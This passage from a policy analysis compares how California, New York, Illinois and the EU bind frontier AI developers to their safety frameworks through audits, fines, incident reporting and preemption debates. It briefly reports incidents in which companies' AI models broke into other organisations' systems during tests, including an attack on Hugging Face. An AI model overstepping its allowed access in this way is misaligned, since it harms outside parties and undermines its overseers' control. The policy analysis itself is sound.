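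SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold limits this danger. A start-up with $20 million in revenue does not have to write a safety framework, however strict the rules for OpenAI become. But every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report critical incidents. If California added a monitoring duty to that requirement, some smaller companies would have to comply, though few small companies can afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover.

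Monitoring costs rise with the amount of computing covered, so a company that runs fewer models pays less. But committees and specialist staff are harder to scale down, and they would be the greatest burden for a developer just above the revenue threshold. Kimura's objection is strongest for those companies, and for small ones if legislators later lower the threshold.

Anthropic is open to a similar suspicion, since it was already publishing much of what SB 53 requires when it endorsed the bill. At the August hearing, Guru raised the possibility of lowering the law's threshold for training compute, which could bring in more of Anthropic's smaller competitors. But her reason was that less capable models were also doing dangerous things, and she pointed out that one of the models in Anthropic's incidents was not a frontier model.

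Others think the companies are trying to improve their image. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider suggested that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. This may be part of the motive, and publicly requesting a law that might never pass requires little of the company. But the episode was a risky way to advertise. The Attorney General opened an investigation because of it and has since sued the company.

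Neither suspicion is much evidence about whether the proposed rule would work. According to the collective-action argument, companies are self-interested and will support a common rule when they expect to do better under it than in a race. Kimura himself accepted that the new requirements could both protect OpenAI from competition and be necessary, saying that "both of those statements can exist at the same time". A legal duty to monitor would also bind OpenAI, which can currently drop its own monitoring whenever it becomes inconvenient.

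## How New York, Illinois and the European Union bind developers

By the time OpenAI asked California for a stronger law in August 2026, New York and Illinois had passed their own laws, and the European Union had just gained the power to enforce its AI Act against developers of the most capable models. The consequences of weakening a published commitment differ under each law.

| | Minimum content of a framework | Changing the framework | Outside checks | Rivals' conduct | Maximum fine |
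|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The company's approach to ten topics | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | None | Not mentioned | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | How the company handles the same ten topics, "in detail" | Same as California | None, but a state office can add reporting rules | Not mentioned | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
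| Illinois, SB 315 | The company's approach to the same ten topics | Same as California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Not mentioned | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Measurable risk tiers, safeguards for each tier, and criteria for acceptable risk | Give the regulator the new version and a changelog within five business days | Independent evaluators for most new models | Some duties lapse if a more capable model is free to download | 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

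The three American laws share most of their wording, including California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will run the same models in those states as everywhere else.

In California, New York and Illinois, a company that openly drops a safety commitment suffers only harm to its reputation, because it doesn't need any official to accept its reason. New York and Illinois go beyond California mainly in how they deal with vague commitments and hidden breaches.

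### New York's power to write rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed those changes into law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes also lowered the maximum fines. A first violation will cost a company at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and later ones at most $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

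New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. New York can also fine a company for failing to publish a "compliant" document, so the state could argue that a promise to use outside testers "where appropriate" is too vague to comply. California's legislators removed wording similar to New York's from SB 53 before passing it.

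New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the act and consider new reporting or publication requirements. The office could probably require companies to list every material change to their frameworks. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) had been its legal framework, such a list would have shown readers the 27 changes that the company failed to identify when it rewrote the RSP. The rulemaking section does not cover setting safeguards, so the office probably could not order a company to restore one.

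Large developers will pay the office's costs, which should make it easier to hire specialists. Before they develop or run a frontier model in the state, they must file a statement naming their owners and contacts. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that registration had opened. The statement doesn't have to cover safety, so registering is not the same as getting a licence.

New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. But New York copied California's four definitions of such an incident, so OpenAI could have made the same argument that its models' attack on Hugging Face did not count. New York's act also has no section protecting whistleblowers, although California's SB 53 relies heavily on them.

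### What an Illinois audit can find

Stanford Law School's *California's “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". Illinois will be the first state to require outside auditors to check whether developers act on those intentions. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Parts of it take effect in January 2027, but developers won't have to publish a framework or undergo audits until a year later.

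Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year:

- The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result.
- The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. It may make the auditor work on its premises and restrict copying or note-taking.
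- The auditor must report material deviations from the law's requirements, explain the reasons for them and assess the company's internal controls.
- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, so breaking a commitment in it counts as a deviation. Cooley (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work.

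An audit would have helped with some of the disputes of February 2026. An auditor could have found out which model was behind Google's updated Deep Think, which outsiders still don't know. An outside auditor would also have had to examine OpenAI's interpretation of its framework and decide whether the framework required safeguards against misalignment for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the model of developers A and B, audits raise p, the probability that someone detects a breach.

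The audits are annual, so an auditor may report a breach many months after the company released the model. The state also receives only a redacted report, from which the company can remove trade secrets and security information. The act requires the company to keep an unredacted copy but does not clearly entitle officials to see it.

The developer also chooses its auditor, which gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. Independent experts may be scarce too. According to Ziosi and her co-authors, one person who helped write Carnegie's report on SB 53 has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves are normal in a small field and do not imply that anyone acted improperly. But Illinois sets no waiting period between working for a developer and auditing it.

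Developers had some influence on the audit rules. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified the auditors' qualifications and the content of the audits partly in response to concerns from Anthropic. They also postponed the start from 2027 to 2028.

### Auditing a company against its own rules

An audit does little about weak or vague promises. If a company promises outside experts four weeks to test each model but gives them one week, the auditor reports a deviation. If the company first changes the promise to say that experts will get time to test "where appropriate", the auditor has nothing to report, even though the experts still get only one week.

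Writing for the Midas Project, Gallagher argues that AI companies both assess their own compliance and write "the (largely inadequate) standards they're graded against". Illinois will have an outside party assess compliance, but the companies will still write the standards.

In financial auditing, too, someone other than the company being audited writes the standards. Suppose a company earns $100 million and spends $120 million. If it could write its own accounting rules, it might decide that $40 million of wages didn't count as a cost and report a profit of $20 million. An honest auditor could confirm that the company had followed its own rules, but investors would still be misled. Common rules prevent this and let investors compare companies.

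The usual objection to such rules is that the science of AI safety is too immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that experts have not agreed on how to evaluate models for loss of control, self-improvement, or even abilities in hacking and weapons development. xAI's honesty limit shows the danger of fixing a standard too early. If a legislature had copied that limit into law in 2025, the law would have required a test that xAI has since revised and that critics thought measured the wrong thing from the start.

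This is a good argument against putting particular tests and scores into law. It is weaker against rules about how companies test and report, such as how much time evaluators get or whether a company must list its changes, because those rules remain useful when the tests change. Accounting standards were also incomplete at first. The accounting profession proposed "generally accepted accounting principles" after the 1929 stock market crash, and standard-setters have revised them ever since.

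### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU has gone furthest towards holding developers to standards set by outsiders. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks to areas such as public health, safety and fundamental rights. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of the Code of Practice, which explains in detail how a company can comply.

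Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI signed it, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes. Meta refused because it thought the Code could harm innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

The Code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are more demanding than the American laws. A signatory must define measurable tiers for each main risk, including at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must take steps such as holding the model back or adding safeguards.

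This comes closer to a legal pause commitment than anything in the state laws, but the company still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, states that the Code does not require the template's risk tiers or safeguards. A signatory could therefore set a high limit on acceptable risk, though it would have to justify that limit to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

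The Code also makes some commitments hard to remove. If a signatory deleted its promise of four weeks of outside testing, it would have to give the AI Office the unredacted new framework within five business days of approving it, with a changelog explaining how and why it changed. The deletion would also achieve little, because the Code itself requires independent evaluators for most new models and suggests that at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. A signatory can go without independent evaluators if the new model is no riskier than an earlier one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searches early but can't find qualified evaluators.

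The public may learn less about such a change in Europe than in California. A signatory need only publish a summary of its framework, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So a company could retreat from its commitments without the public noticing, but it could not hide this from the regulator.

Signatories must also keep their frameworks at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond the best practice accepted among developers. A company that lowers its standards alone may therefore no longer meet the Code. The rule is weaker against a general decline, because accepted practice may fall if all the companies lower their standards together, though the Code also counts advances in research toward the state of the art.

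### Allowances for competitors

None of the three state laws mentions competitor clauses, so companies can include them. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, warns that these clauses could increase total risk. For example, two poorly protected models give an attacker two chances to find one that will help.

The Code has no general competitor clause, but it drops the requirement to protect a model against theft if a more capable model is already free to download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little. As other developers release better open models, companies will have to protect fewer of their older models.

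A signatory that wanted to weaken its safeguards because a rival was careless would have to convince the AI Office that its own model's risks were still acceptable. In the American states, a developer would only have to follow whatever conditions it had written for itself.

### Fines and enforcement in Europe

The possible European fines are also much larger. At OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the maximum of 3% is $1.5 billion. In the earlier example, OpenAI saved about $29 million by cutting a four-week test to one week. About a one-in-fifty chance of the maximum European fine would cancel out that saving, while a $3 million fine under the state laws would not, even if OpenAI were certain to receive it.

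The Commission would rarely impose the maximum, and it would have to prove a breach of the AI Act, because the Code is not formally binding. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

It needs enough experts to use those powers well. The people who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and urged the Commission to pay far more than normal government salaries. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier.

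The first test of these powers is at an early stage. As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal investigations of OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing investigations and might open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies.

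The inquiries concern the incidents in which the companies' models got into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on them in October. Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies, because it exempts research (Constantin, *'AI must remain under human direction'*, 2026). According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research.

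The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading of the law. In a passage quoted by METR, the Commission says that a model's life begins at the start of its main training run and that developers must assess risks throughout that life. The Code also covers development before release. It requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days of learning that their model was involved, whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fits that description better than it fits California's definitions.

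The outcome will matter for promises about internal models, which are especially hard for outsiders to check. If the research exemption covers these tests, the EU will have little power over such promises until a company prepares to release a model. If it doesn't, the AI Office could examine the kind of conduct that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research not to investigate.

### Anthropic's proposals for a stronger law

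In June 2026, nine months after endorsing SB 53, Anthropic (2026) wrote that transparency alone is "not sufficient" for advanced AI. It proposed a law, mainly for the US federal government, that would require large developers to:

- certify every year that they have followed their safety frameworks
- publish a report on their models' overall risks at least every six months
- regularly hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models and publish a review.

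Fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue. Anthropic also suggested ways for a government agency to block unsafe models, but as options, not firm recommendations. The agency could act if a company skipped its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could then fine the company, bar new releases until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could require the agency to go to court first.

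Anthropic's proposal would address companies that openly drop their commitments in a way the state laws don't. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has kept its promises, while the evaluator in Anthropic's proposal would check whether its models are dangerous. A company that deleted a promise to add a safeguard could still face a ban if the missing safeguard left a serious risk. The same rule would apply to the company's large rivals, which addresses one of Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause commitment four months earlier. It would also cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research but have too little revenue to fall under SB 53's main duties.

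The proposals also have gaps. A framework would have to describe how the company modifies it, but Anthropic did not list a duty to publish or justify each change, so SB 53 is stricter on that point. Anthropic also kept California's rule that a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury. A month later, the attack on Hugging Face showed why that definition is too narrow.

The plan also works only if evaluators can recognise a significant catastrophic risk. Anthropic acknowledged that a mature system of independent evaluation does not yet exist and suggested public funding to build one. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluators, it suggested that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, a protection that Illinois lacks.

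Anthropic has an interest in these proposals because it already publishes regular risk reports and has a process for external reviews. But a power to block releases would also apply to Anthropic, whose best-known safety promise is no longer binding.

### What federal preemption would do

Congress could pass a law that replaces or blocks all the state laws, which is called federal preemption. The White House recommended preemption for AI on 20 March 2026, but Congress does not appear to have passed it by early December. The states have continued to legislate. Hochul signed New York's amendments a week after the recommendation, and Illinois passed its audit requirement that summer.

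At the time of SB 53, Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were pushing for a federal law to block state AI laws, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*.

If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework would become voluntary in the United States. The companies could stop following them or change them without giving a reason. European Union rules would still apply to models sold in the EU, but the public would see less of what companies told the regulator. Lawsuits over deceptive safety promises might still be possible, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the law.

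A federal law copied from SB 53 would still require developers to publish and follow a framework, but it could end New York's power to write further rules and cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place. ARI opposes using SB 53 as the federal standard because SB 53 has no way to verify compliance. Illinois partly guarded against this problem by letting developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires comparable independent audits, but Congress could override that condition too.

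A stronger federal law is also possible. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that a possible federal bill is drawing on the core elements of the state laws. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes a draft that would require two audits a year and allow fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Developers would still write their own frameworks, so the audits would have the same weakness as those in Illinois.

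Anthropic wants Congress to leave state laws alone unless it passes a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic says that even then, Congress should override only the state rules that the new regime directly replaces.

The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that Congress could abolish state laws quickly, while a federal replacement might take years to build. During that gap, a developer could remove commitments from its framework without having to publish or explain the changes. If the new federal law then required companies only to follow their current frameworks, it would hold them only to the weakened versions.
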